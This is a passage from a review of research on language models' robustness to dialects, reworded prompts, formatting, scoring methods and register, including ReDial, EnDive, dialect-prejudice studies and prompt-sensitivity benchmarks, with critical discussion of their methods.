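Ziems and colleagues had 72 native speakers check about 19,000 pairs of sentences. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to judge, 74 were right more than 95 per cent of the time, and none fell below 81 per cent. Speakers accepted a smaller share of the Indian English questions, 66.1 per cent, because a single question can contain several changes and any of them may be wrong. If a question contains eight changes and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole question has a 66 per cent chance.

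In one test, the language model RoBERTa answered questions about a passage, with only the questions in dialect. It scored 81.8 out of 100 on standard questions, 81.5 on Chicano English, 79.1 on Appalachian, 76.6 on African American, 76.1 on Indian and 68.8 on Colloquial Singapore English. The drop was larger in translation from English into German, where the BLEU score of a version of Meta's NLLB system fell from 42.6 on standard English to 34.2 on African American English and 25.3 on Colloquial Singapore English.

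### Problems rewritten by speakers

ReDial, Lin and colleagues' set of 1,216 human-written pairs, contains 314 programming tasks, 362 logic questions, 300 maths problems and 240 planning problems. Each planning problem lists the steps of a job, such as buying a fishing pole and driving to a lake, and the task is to work out how quickly someone could finish if some steps can happen at the same time.

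The 13 writers described themselves as proficient speakers of African American English, and those who rewrote the programming tasks had a background in computer science. The writers had to leave numbers, units, names and code unchanged but could add fillers to sound natural. The annotation website blocked copying and pasting to discourage the use of AI. In one maths problem, "How much money is John missing if he has $50" became "How much money John be missin' if he got $50".

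The researchers tested the models in late 2024. This table gives the percentage of problems that some of the models solved when not told to reason step by step.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | 53.0 | 42.1 | 10.9 |
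| Llama-3-8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |

Across all the models, the average fell from 59.7 to 52.9 per cent. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B.

Planning problems account for about 9 points of GPT-4o's 11.6-point drop. It solved 78.3 per cent of them in Standard English but only 31.2 per cent in African American English. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its score on the dialect versions of these problems rose to 66.2 per cent, and its overall drop shrank to 4.3 points. The dialect wording may have made GPT-4o less likely to work through the steps unprompted. If so, much of the drop came from how it approached the problems rather than from a failure to understand them.

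Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each problem in Standard English before answering. This generally raised scores on both the dialect and standard versions, but the dialect scores stayed below the original scores on the standard versions. Rephrasing also made the answers longer, so dialect speakers would pay more and still get worse results than Standard English speakers get without it.

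### Unfamiliar wording or something more

Unpredictable wording alone cannot explain why Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium do worse on the dialect problems than on the standard ones. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 9.4 for Llama-3.1-70B on the standard problems and 17.5 on the dialect ones. Lin and colleagues replaced, deleted and added letters and words in the standard problems until their perplexity exceeded that of the dialect versions. Both models still did better on the damaged text than on the dialect.

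Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, reached a similar result with a corrected version of ReDial. Yang removed duplicates and repaired some corrupted questions, including one that said "newman conway python_function" instead of "newman conway sequence". On nine small models, the dialect versions lowered accuracy by about 3.1 points, while random damage to the letters and machine translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. Deleting 15 per cent of the letters made the text less predictable than the dialect did but lowered accuracy less.

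Neither control deals with formality. The standard problems read like an exam, while one dialect version of a programming task includes "Aight, Listen" and "feel me?". Lin and colleagues found that the word pieces that best distinguished the dialect versions were an apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". Several of these are just as common in the casual speech of people who do not speak the dialect. Translation is a partial control, since it replaces nearly every word, but it keeps the formal tone. A better control would have speakers of Standard English rewrite the same problems as if talking to a friend.

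Yang also tested whether the accuracy gap comes from the way models split text into short pieces, called tokens. Models often need more tokens for dialect spellings. For example, a model might read "building" as one token but "buildin'" as three. Yang removed this difference by forcing nine models to read one letter at a time. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the splitting is probably not the main cause. However, these models had been trained on normally split text, so the experiment does not rule out an effect during training.

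Another of Yang's experiments compared how different texts would adjust a model during training. On a scale where 1 means identical adjustments, the two dialect versions of a problem scored 0.35, while two unrelated problems in Standard English scored 0.57. Yang concludes that dialect is harder for models to learn from. But a Standard English problem and a copy with randomly capitalised letters scored only 0.34. The measure seems to depend strongly on how the text looks, so it is weak evidence of whether a model learns the same content from both dialects.

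Newer models still lose accuracy in African American English. All eight that Yang ran on the full set of tasks did worse, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, fell from 91.1 to 88.0 per cent, or about 37 more wrong answers in 1,200 problems. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where GPT-5.5 never failed both versions of the same problem, the McNemar test statistic would be about 5, above the 3.84 needed for significance in a single comparison. GPT-o1 lost a similar 2.6 points on the original ReDial, but the test has since changed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

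### Five dialects rewritten by GPT-4o

*EnDive* covers more dialects than ReDial because GPT-4o did the rewriting. The preprint reports results for five models on 12 existing tests, and the published version covers seven models. The developers discarded any rewrite with a BLEU score of 0.7 or more against the original because they considered it barely changed. This makes the test harder but less typical of real dialect messages, which are sometimes almost identical to standard English.

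These are the accuracy figures, in per cent, for DeepSeek-v3 on maths problems and on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

| Variety | Maths, direct | Maths, step by step | Pronouns, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American (average) | 89.4 | 90.2 | 81.6 |
| African American | 60.9 | 84.1 | 54.8 |
| Chicano | 59.5 | 77.2 | 55.0 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 51.3 | 78.4 | 54.7 |
| Indian | 60.4 | 87.1 | 62.6 |
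| Jamaican | 60.1 | 80.9 | 54.2 |

The losses are surprisingly similar given how much these dialects differ. Chicano English has a grammar close to Standard American, and RoBERTa lost only 0.3 points on it in the rule-based test. DeepSeek-v3, a far stronger model, lost about 30 points on Chicano maths problems. This larger loss seems more likely to come from GPT-4o's rewriting changing something besides dialect than from the difference in tasks. On the pronoun questions, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the rewriting may have altered the pronouns being tested.

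Other results suggest the same. When reasoning step by step on one set of programming problems, DeepSeek-v3 scored 83 to 87 per cent in the five dialects and about 74 per cent in Standard English. It seems unlikely that dialect could help that much. The filter may have contributed to the gap, because it removed different questions for each dialect.

Native speakers gave samples of the rewrites average scores of at least 6 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality. This suggests most of the rewrites were good, but a minority of the questions could be broken despite the high average. The developers also used GPT-4o to rate the fluency of its own rewrites, which is weak evidence. DeepSeek-v3 lost only 1 or 2 points on tests such as yes-or-no questions about a passage, and those figures seem more believable.

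### Whether the test dialects are realistic

Critics of synthetic dialect say that it exaggerates how people talk and can become a stereotype. For *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers, many of them linguists, how common features from the eWAVE atlas are in their own varieties. Their ratings agreed with the atlas for only 34 per cent of features. An earlier system had used eWAVE rules to produce a sentence beginning "Thou have any tips", and Irish annotators objected that "thou" is archaic. The same text kept the American spelling "organize" because eWAVE covers only grammar.

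Part of the problem is that a rule can be too general. eWAVE records that many varieties have a plural form of "you", but a program that follows this entry may write "y'all" for speakers who say "youse".

Exaggeration does lower scores, though perhaps not by much. Ziems and colleagues asked speakers to correct the ungrammatical questions in their Indian English test. RoBERTa scored 81.8 on the standard questions, 77.7 on the corrected version and 76.1 on the uncorrected one, so the rules had overstated the drop by 1.6 points. But the speakers were correcting the program's output, so they had little reason to add Indian vocabulary or phrasing that the rules had missed.

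On ReDial, by contrast, rules understated the drop. The two results are compatible because rules can overstate the real drop by inserting too many grammatical features, or understate it by leaving out the words and phrases that give models the most trouble.

Human writers can exaggerate too, especially when paid to write in dialect. In "How much money John be missin'", for example, the habitual "be" looks out of place, because John is short of money for a single trip. The writer may use "be" more broadly than linguists describe, or may have added it to make the sentence sound more like the dialect.

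Starting with text that people wrote for their own purposes avoids this problem. In 2020 Groenwold and others published a collection of real tweets in African American English, each with a human rewrite in Standard English, so any artificial wording is in the rewrites. Yang used a neural network to measure how similar the two versions were in meaning. The tweets scored 0.92, while all five of Multi-VALUE's rule-generated dialects scored above 0.98, which fits the view that rules change too little. However, the tweets are also casual and have no right answers, so they cannot replace a reasoning test.

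Rules still have an advantage for finding out which dialect features cause a model's errors. A researcher can use them to insert only double negatives, or to raise the share of dialect features step by step, which a human writer would find difficult. But Ziems and colleagues themselves recommend testing a system on plenty of real data before giving it to users.

### Vietnamese and Bengali

For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) hired people from six regions to rewrite 400 standard Vietnamese items. The tasks were recognising emotions, judging whether one statement follows from another, finding an answer in a passage, and answering multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average drop in performance for ten models, and how unpredictable each dialect was to a small language model compared with standard Vietnamese.

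| Region | Perplexity ÷ standard | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.93 | −0.4 |
| South | 1.49 | 1.8 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 1.90 | 2.4 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | 2.2 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | 4.7 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | 6.2 |

Written standard Vietnamese is closest to the northern variety, which may explain why models did slightly better on northern rewrites. The drops in performance track perplexity almost exactly. This does not contradict the ReDial result, because ReDial compared dialect with typing errors, which can make text unpredictable without hiding its meaning. Among dialects of one language, a less familiar dialect probably contains more words that a model fails to understand.

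Scores fell most on finding an answer in a passage, by an average of 5.2 points. The question was in dialect but the passage was in standard Vietnamese, so the model had to match words across the two. The same problem would arise when a user asks in dialect about an official document.

Faulty rewrites could explain some of the drop, which averaged 2.8 points. Reviewers judged that 6.5 per cent of the rewrites failed to preserve the meaning and that another 21.4 per cent preserved it only partly. But GPT-4o lost only about 1 point on the same rewrites, and it should have lost more if many of the questions had become unanswerable. Trouble with dialect therefore probably explains most of the 9 or 10 points that the weakest models lost on the dialect of Quang Binh to Hue. The researchers also picked items that were likely to contain dialect words when rewritten, so ordinary messages might cause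 smaller drops.

*Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* covers 19 models and nine dialects, including those of Chittagong, Sylhet and Rangpur. To convert a standard question into dialect, a program finds similar sentences among about 32,000 existing sentence pairs, and a language model uses those pairs as examples. The model therefore has far more real dialect to imitate than the three sentences per dialect used for EnDive. The researchers set aside another 1,250 pairs to check the translations. A language model also helps score the answers, so a model might lose marks because the judge misinterpreted the dialect. Yang's similarity scores also deserve some caution, since such scores missed wrong dialect words in Bengali.

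### Recognising a dialect and writing in it

People use "dialect robustness" to mean several abilities. So far the tests have measured whether a model answers correctly, but a model might also need to identify a dialect, write in it, or avoid prejudice against people who use it.

Identifying a dialect matters when a word's meaning depends on it. Oh and colleagues give the example of asking a shopping assistant for red pants, which are trousers in the United States and underwear in Britain. They created conversations in nine national varieties of English and asked 17 models to identify the variety. The best models averaged under 70 per cent accuracy, and none reached 50 per cent on Canadian English. Models tended to mistake Canadian and Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British.

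Some of these mistakes are reasonable. Canadian spelling combines British "colour" with American "organize", and a short message may contain neither. A fair test would need to show how often Canadians can identify such messages as Canadian.

Oh and colleagues suggest that failing to identify a dialect could lead to mistakes in later tasks, such as reasoning. The evidence for this is weak. Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of nine models, and it could tell African American English from Standard English at least 99 per cent of the time. Telling two varieties apart is much easier than choosing among nine, but the result shows that the models contained information about the dialect even though they answered less accurately. Misidentification better explains errors with individual words.

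*DialectGen* (2025) tested 17 image and video generators on prompts from six English dialects. Replacing one standard word with a dialect word lowered their scores by about a third to a half. A short prompt provides little context for inferring what an unfamiliar word means. For example, a model that has not learned "brinjal", the Indian English word for aubergine, could draw many different objects for "two brinjals on a table".

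Writing in a dialect is harder to judge, because speakers may not want a model to imitate them. Oh and colleagues asked annotators which grammatical features of their dialect a model should use in its replies, and annotators for some dialects rejected up to 90 per cent of the features. All the annotators said that people in their country use "like" as in "I am, like, really tired", but none wanted a model to use it that way. A model that answers a dialect speaker in fairly standard grammar, with local spelling and vocabulary, may therefore be doing what the speaker prefers. In the Arabic translation test, by contrast, the user had explicitly asked for Egyptian.

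Models also make mistakes when they try to write in other varieties of English. Oh and colleagues found that even strong models fell back on standard grammar when told to use other forms, so the researchers had to apply the rules one at a time. One model changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant", and models often used British spellings for Philippine English, which follows American spelling. Training models to choose suitable replies also made them better at identifying dialects, so the two abilities seem to be related.

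### Judging the speaker

A model can interpret a message correctly and still be biased against the person who wrote it. This problem predates chatbots. Ziems and colleagues cite several studies from 2019 onwards that found hate-speech filters biased against African American English.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested language models with a method that linguists use on people. In the original method, listeners hear one person speak in two dialects and rate the speaker's character each time, without knowing it is the same person. The researchers gave models texts in African American English and Standard English, never mentioning race in the prompts, and measured which adjectives the models assigned high probability to when describing the speaker.

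The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the associations were much more positive. Training on human feedback, which developers use partly to make models less offensive, improved the models' overt statements about race but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

The prejudice also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted about 69 per cent of African American English speakers and 62 per cent of Standard English speakers. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 28 and 23 per cent respectively. No court decides cases this way, so the percentages do not predict real outcomes. But a model that an employer uses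 to screen written applications could show the same bias, because it would process the applicant's own writing.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that models associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and made biased decisions about them. Unlike in the earlier study, telling a model that somebody speaks a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in the dialect. Developers may have trained models to avoid open prejudice about race but not about German dialects.

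Prejudice could also enter through reward models, which score possible answers while developers train a language model on human preferences. Yang gave ten reward models the same problems and correct answers in Standard and African American English. Eight scored the two versions differently on average. They scored Standard English higher for programming and African American English slightly higher for logic and planning. The differences were small, and a model's score for a maths problem is weak evidence of how it would judge the problem's author, so these results neither support nor contradict the earlier findings on prejudice.

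Yang also had the reward models score single words as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than words found only in the standard texts, such as "calculate" and "regardless". The words also differ in meaning, so the difference in scores may have nothing to do with dialect.

Users may notice a difference in tone even when the model makes no decision about them. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, which Lin and colleagues cite, reports that speakers of English dialects found replies to dialect messages more negative than replies to standard ones. A test that counts only correct answers would not detect this difference in tone.

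## Reworded prompts since 2023

A paraphrase in standard English changes much less than a switch of dialect, so it is more surprising when a paraphrase also leads to wrong answers. Researchers had found such cases before chatbots became common. In 2018 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues searched for rewrites that kept the meaning of a question but changed a system's answer. One system for answering questions about pictures answered that a tray was pink when the question used the spelling "color" and green when it used "colour". In 2020 Ribeiro and others published CheckList, a method for testing language systems. In its invariance tests, the tester changes a detail that should not matter, such as the city named in a tweet to an airline, and counts how often the answer changes.

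Researchers can reword more parts of the input with language models than with earlier systems. A prompt, the whole text that a model receives, usually contains an instruction and a question, and sometimes solved examples. Rewording the instruction can have quite a different effect from rewording the question.

### Formatting and instructions

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the formatting of prompts but kept the wording the same. A program varied the capitalization of labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", the punctuation and spacing around them, and the numbering of the answer options. For each of 53 tasks, they calculated the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy over 10 random formats.

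On one task, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B varied by 76 points depending on the prompt's format. This was the most extreme result, and the median difference across models and tasks was 7.5 points. Both figures compare the best format with the worst, so a typical change in format has a smaller effect. Format could still change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14 per cent of the time.

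Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instruction instead and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote an average of more than 200 versions of the instruction per task, and people removed the faulty ones.

Changing one word could help one model and harm another. When "Write a word that excludes the letter" became "Write a word that lacks the letter", accuracy fell from 54 to 12 per cent for Google's Flan-T5-large but rose from 19 to 81 per cent for the larger Flan-T5-XL. The scores are consistent with a test of 26 items, one for each letter, in which each item would be worth almost 4 points. Even with so few items, changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

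For 15 of the 25 tasks, the researchers found two valid instructions that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. These are worst cases, since each task had about 200 instructions and therefore roughly 20,000 possible pairs. Agreement across all the instructions is a fairer measure, and it was strong for only two tasks.

Mizrahi and colleagues suggest choosing a score to suit the purpose. A company that builds a model into a product can search for the best instruction and always use it, so its developers need the model's highest score. Developers presenting a new model should report its average over many instructions, which shows how well it performs when instructions are reworded. For a chatbot that does many different tasks, the researchers propose a combined score that is high only if the best score is high and the average is close to it.

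### Reworded questions

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports tests of 34 models on six standard multiple-choice benchmarks that developers use to compare models. GPT-4o mini reworded each of nearly 53,000 questions five times, while the instruction stayed the same.

On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions of a question 70 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Most models also lost accuracy on the rewordings. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects from history to law, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five did about the same and one did better.

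These counts do not show how large the losses were. The researchers compared each model's original score with 1,000 others, each calculated by picking a random wording for every question. The differences caused by these random picks largely average out over thousands of questions, so the 1,000 scores were probably very close together, and a model could count as doing worse after losing less than a point.

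The models' rankings hardly changed when the prompts were reworded. Kendall's tau between the rankings on the original and reworded prompts was above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is partly because the models differed so much in ability, with average scores from 24 to 87 per cent.

Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. The researchers could not fully explain this, but some weak models may have chosen the same option number every time, because six of the weakest had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22 and 27 per cent. Among larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

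Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models. A language model either replaced words with synonyms or rearranged sentences while keeping almost all the words, for example by turning "Maslow proposed the idea" into "The idea was proposed by Maslow". The table shows the average drops in score and how closely the new rankings matched the originals.

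| Test | Drop, synonyms | Drop, rearranged | Tau, synonyms | Tau, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, per cent) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, finding an answer in a passage (word overlap, per cent) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, clinical questions (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Synonyms hurt performance more than rearrangement did on all three tests, and by far the most on MMLU. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on sentence structure.

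They also call leaderboards brittle, meaning the rankings of models by benchmark score. Yet MMLU had the largest drop in scores and the most stable ranking, because most of the good models lost similar amounts, between 7 and 10 points. The ranking changed more on AMEGA, where 18 of the 23 models scored between 30 and 40 points and a small loss could move a model down several places.

Larger models lost more than smaller ones on MMLU but less on the other two tests. Part of the MMLU result is a floor effect, since the smallest model scored only 13 per cent to begin with and had few points to lose. Among the models that scored well, size made little difference. Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 points, and Qwen3-235B, with almost 60 times as many parameters, lost 9.4.

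*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that, among 50 models, larger ones were less sensitive. It measured how the words of a prompt combine inside the model to produce its output score. This combination can change even when the answer does not, so the two results need not conflict.

### When the scoring is at fault

Rewording a prompt can change the form of a model's answer without making it wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from scoring methods that can mark such answers wrong.

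Suppose the reference answer to a question about a story is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years". A scorer that requires an exact match gives it 0. A common alternative is the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference (*P*) with the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer (*R*):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Only "years" matches, so both shares are 1/2 and the F1 score is 0.5. If a different instruction leads the model to write "50 years", its score doubles, although both answers are correct.

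Multiple-choice tests can also record an answer the model would not have given. In likelihood scoring, a program picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its next output, without letting the model write a reply. One of Hua and colleagues' instructions is to answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows it might give "I" a probability of 97 per cent, "A" 0.4 per cent and "B" 0.2 per cent. The program would record A, even if the model's full reply would have been "I have chosen option B".

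Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instruction. They compared scoring methods such as likelihood scoring with a judge, a second language model that checks whether each answer matches the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, likelihood scores for Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the instruction. Their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 28 points, compared with about half a point for the judge's scores. Rankings of four of the models were also much more consistent across instructions with the judge, as the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

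For maths problems, the researchers instead used rules that recognise equivalent formulas, and the rankings were as stable as with the judge.

These results cast doubt on the earlier figures. Sclar and colleagues mainly used a form of likelihood scoring, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on most of their tasks. Hua and colleagues did not rescore the 76-point case, but they tested an older model from the same family, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The standard deviation of its scores fell from 14 points to 2 when the judge scored the answers.

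A smaller drop under lenient scoring does not always mean that the model was more robust than it seemed, because its score on the original questions is also higher. With synonyms on SQuAD, GPT-5-mini lost 4.0 points by exact match, 3.5 by F1 and 1.6 by a measure of similarity in meaning. On the original questions, it had fallen short of a perfect score by 25.1, 10.5 and 6.3 points respectively. Synonyms therefore increased its shortfall by more under the two lenient measures, by 33 per cent under F1 and 25 per cent under similarity in meaning, compared with 16 per cent under exact match.

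Likelihood scoring can also favour answers with familiar phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* counters this by giving every option, right or wrong, several wordings and comparing the most probable wording of each.

### What better scoring leaves unexplained

Better scoring made the average scores more stable, but many individual results still changed. Hua and colleagues had people mark the model's answers to 300 questions under all 12 instructions. For 27 per cent of the questions, the model was right under some instructions and wrong under others. The figure was 48 per cent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

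Hua and colleagues instead emphasise that 73 per cent of questions had the same result every time, which they take as evidence of robustness. But rigid scoring cannot explain why results changed on the other 27 per cent, because people marked these answers. Marking errors are not a good explanation on the multiple-choice benchmarks either, since the annotators agreed almost perfectly there. On the maths problems, some of the changes may have come from the solved examples in the prompt, which varied along with the instruction.

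The experiment also kept the questions themselves unchanged. It therefore does not show that models can handle reworded questions.

Judge models introduce errors of their own. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) points out that a judge's instructions are also a prompt, so wording can affect both the answer and the marking. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five versions of the same marking instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When the judges rated correctness from 1 to 5, kappa between versions averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for one judge to 0.85 for another. When the researchers repeated identical instructions, kappa was 0.89.

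This is probably less of a problem for Hua and colleagues' results. Their judge only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference, which is easier than grading it from 1 to 5, and its instructions stayed the same within each benchmark. It also agreed closely with human markers on most of the benchmarks, though less well on questions about stories.

Rewording an instruction can break the format of a model's answer while leaving its content mostly unchanged. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight small models to sort news articles into four categories and reply in JSON, a format that programs can read. With the original instruction, Llama-3-8B produced usable JSON for 95 per cent of articles. With one rewording it did so for only 28 per cent, although it chose the same category 92 per cent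 of the time. A program that needed the JSON would therefore fail on most articles, even though the model would appear robust in a test that compared only the categories.

### Memory, faulty rewording and chance

Even with perfect scoring, a model can do worse on reworded questions for reasons other than sensitivity to wording, and each reason needs a different control.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
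|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised the test | The original wording has an advantage, but only for published questions | Write new questions, each in several wordings |
| The rewording changed the meaning | The drop shrinks once faulty rewordings are gone | Have people check every rewording |
| Answers vary at random | Repeating a prompt changes results as often as rewording it | Run each prompt several times |

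**Memorised questions.** If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may recognise the original wording but have to work out the answer to a reworded version. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza found that two small models did worse on reworded science questions. Navarro Carranza considers this consistent with memorisation, but faulty rewordings or real sensitivity to wording could also cause such a drop.

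Older benchmarks have had more time to get into training data, so memorisation could make models more likely to lose accuracy on them when prompts are reworded. In the test of 34 models, somewhat more models did lose accuracy on the older benchmarks, but the correlation (−0.33) was not significant with only six benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues also tried instructions that people had written after the models were trained, and the rankings were still unstable. This makes memorised instructions an unlikely cause, but the questions were older and could have been in the training data.

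Memorising the original wording also cannot explain why rewording turns some wrong answers into right ones. At most, it could explain why the reverse happens more often. None of these studies ran the best test, which would use new questions with all their wordings written at the same time, so that no version could have an advantage from training.

**Faulty rewordings.** Mizrahi and colleagues' checkers rejected 10 per cent of the machine-written instructions on one benchmark and about 16 per cent on another. In the test of 34 models, nobody checked the reworded questions by hand. The researchers argue that these rewordings were sound because the first and last of the five gave the same average accuracy, and because adding more rewordings steadily increased the number of different answers. Both results would also occur if all five rewordings were faulty equally often.

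Some of these rewordings may be faulty, because the prompt told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments. One of the benchmarks, HellaSwag, consists of unfinished passages, and the task is to choose how each one continues. If GPT-4o mini completed a passage, it may have left no option that fits.

Kostić and colleagues give an example in which synonyms probably caused the same kind of problem. In a question about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, the synonym program changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Psychologists do not use that name, so a student who knew the theory might hesitate too. The program had instructions to preserve technical terms, but Kostić and colleagues do not describe any human check.

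Errors like this could explain much of the large drop on MMLU, where answers are often technical terms. On SQuAD, the program had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, and synonyms did only slightly more harm than rearrangement. That fits the explanation, though SQuAD also gives the model a passage to work from. Larger models might lose more on MMLU because they are more likely to have learned the terms that the synonyms replaced.

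One of Maiti and Chowdhury's results also has a simpler explanation than sensitivity to wording. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B produced usable JSON for 98 or 99 per cent of articles under two versions of the instruction, but only 31 per cent under the other two. The JSON needed a field containing three phrases from the article. The two successful versions asked for a "list" of three, while the other two only said that the field must contain three. In the failure that Maiti and Chowdhury quote, Qwen wrote the phrases one after another without the brackets that mark a list. Leaving out the word "list" probably caused many of these failures, but it does not explain Llama-3-8B's results, since that model did badly on a version that included the word and well on one that did not.

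A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually picks each word at random, according to the words' probabilities. Even when the model always picks the most probable word, small differences in how computers do the calculations can change the output. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends repeating an unchanged prompt to measure this variation. It also suggests using paraphrase as a kind of placebo when testing another change.

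Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, ran this control with four models and about 400 questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, two answers to a question differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than from the same one. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness in 17.2 per cent of pairs from different wordings and 6.6 per cent of pairs from the same wording. In the exception, the model got only about 1 per cent of the questions right, so its results could hardly vary.

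Faulty rewordings are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Language models checked the rewordings, and people agreed with 97 to 98 per cent of the verdicts they reviewed. If 3 per cent of rewordings were faulty, about 6 per cent of pairs would include a faulty one, which is less than the 10.6-point difference for Qwen3-8B. However, some rewordings were deliberately formal or casual, so part of the effect may come from register.

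In a larger comparison of more than twenty models, the typical model answered 37 per cent of MMLU questions correctly in some wordings but not in others. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same average accuracy over all wordings, but given five wordings of a question, Llama-3-8B was 10.0 percentage points more likely to get all five right and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right. Llama-3-8B would therefore be the better choice when every answer has to be correct, and Llama-3.1-8B when a user can check the answer and try again.

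Letting a model reason before it answers had mixed effects. Across six sizes of Qwen3, reasoning lowered average accuracy on MMLU by 3.0 points and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points. On school maths problems, it raised that share by more than it raised accuracy. Most of these models are much weaker than the best of late 2026, whose answers may vary less with wording.

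The same data suggest that developers should test a prompt in several wordings instead of repeating one. In the experiment with four models, the chance of getting five right answers out of five was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower with five different wordings than with five attempts at one wording. A developer who repeats one wording will therefore tend to overestimate how reliably the model answers people who phrase the question differently.

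## Register and personal writing style since 2025

Some of the rewordings in the last set of tests were deliberately formal or casual, so they changed register as well as phrasing. Since 2025 several groups have tested register on its own, usually by having a language model rewrite existing questions. Others have tested personal writing style, the habits a writer keeps across situations, such as hedging every claim or never using capitals.

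### More than one kind of informal

Register varies along several dimensions rather than a single scale from formal to informal. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar, such as contractions and past-tense verbs, in texts from 23 registers. He found that many of them rise and fall together, and summarised these patterns as six dimensions. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. One dimension runs from involved writing, as in a chat between friends, to writing packed with information, as in a research article. Another separates narrative from non-narrative text.

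A text's position on a dimension is a weighted sum:

$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{67} w_j f_j$$

Here *f* is how often a feature occurs in the text, and *w* is the weight Biber published for that feature on that dimension. A weight can be negative, or zero if the feature isn't part of that dimension.

Two casual messages can have very different purposes. Someone might write "so we got there and the guy had already left" to tell a story, or "can u check if the 9.15s running" to ask for a fact. A model could perform well on one and poorly on the other.

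Style tests rarely measure these dimensions, partly because the feature counts become stable only in texts of about 400 tokens, far longer than most questions. Testers instead rely on a program that scores formality, or on a written description of the style they want. Two tests of "informal" wording may therefore change different features of the text.

The language model used to rewrite text in another register is another source of error. Nieth and colleagues compared text from seven language models with human writing in five registers, and every model's mix of linguistic features differed measurably from that of the human writing. A casual question written by a model may therefore lack features that people's casual questions have.

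### Questions rewritten in character

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had language models rewrite test questions in the voices of imaginary people. They combined 100 short character descriptions with 12 attributes covering age, education, native language, and gender or sexual identity to make 1,200 personas. The models had to keep all the information, add nothing, and refuse if they could not do the task. A model then checked that each rewritten passage still supported the right answer.

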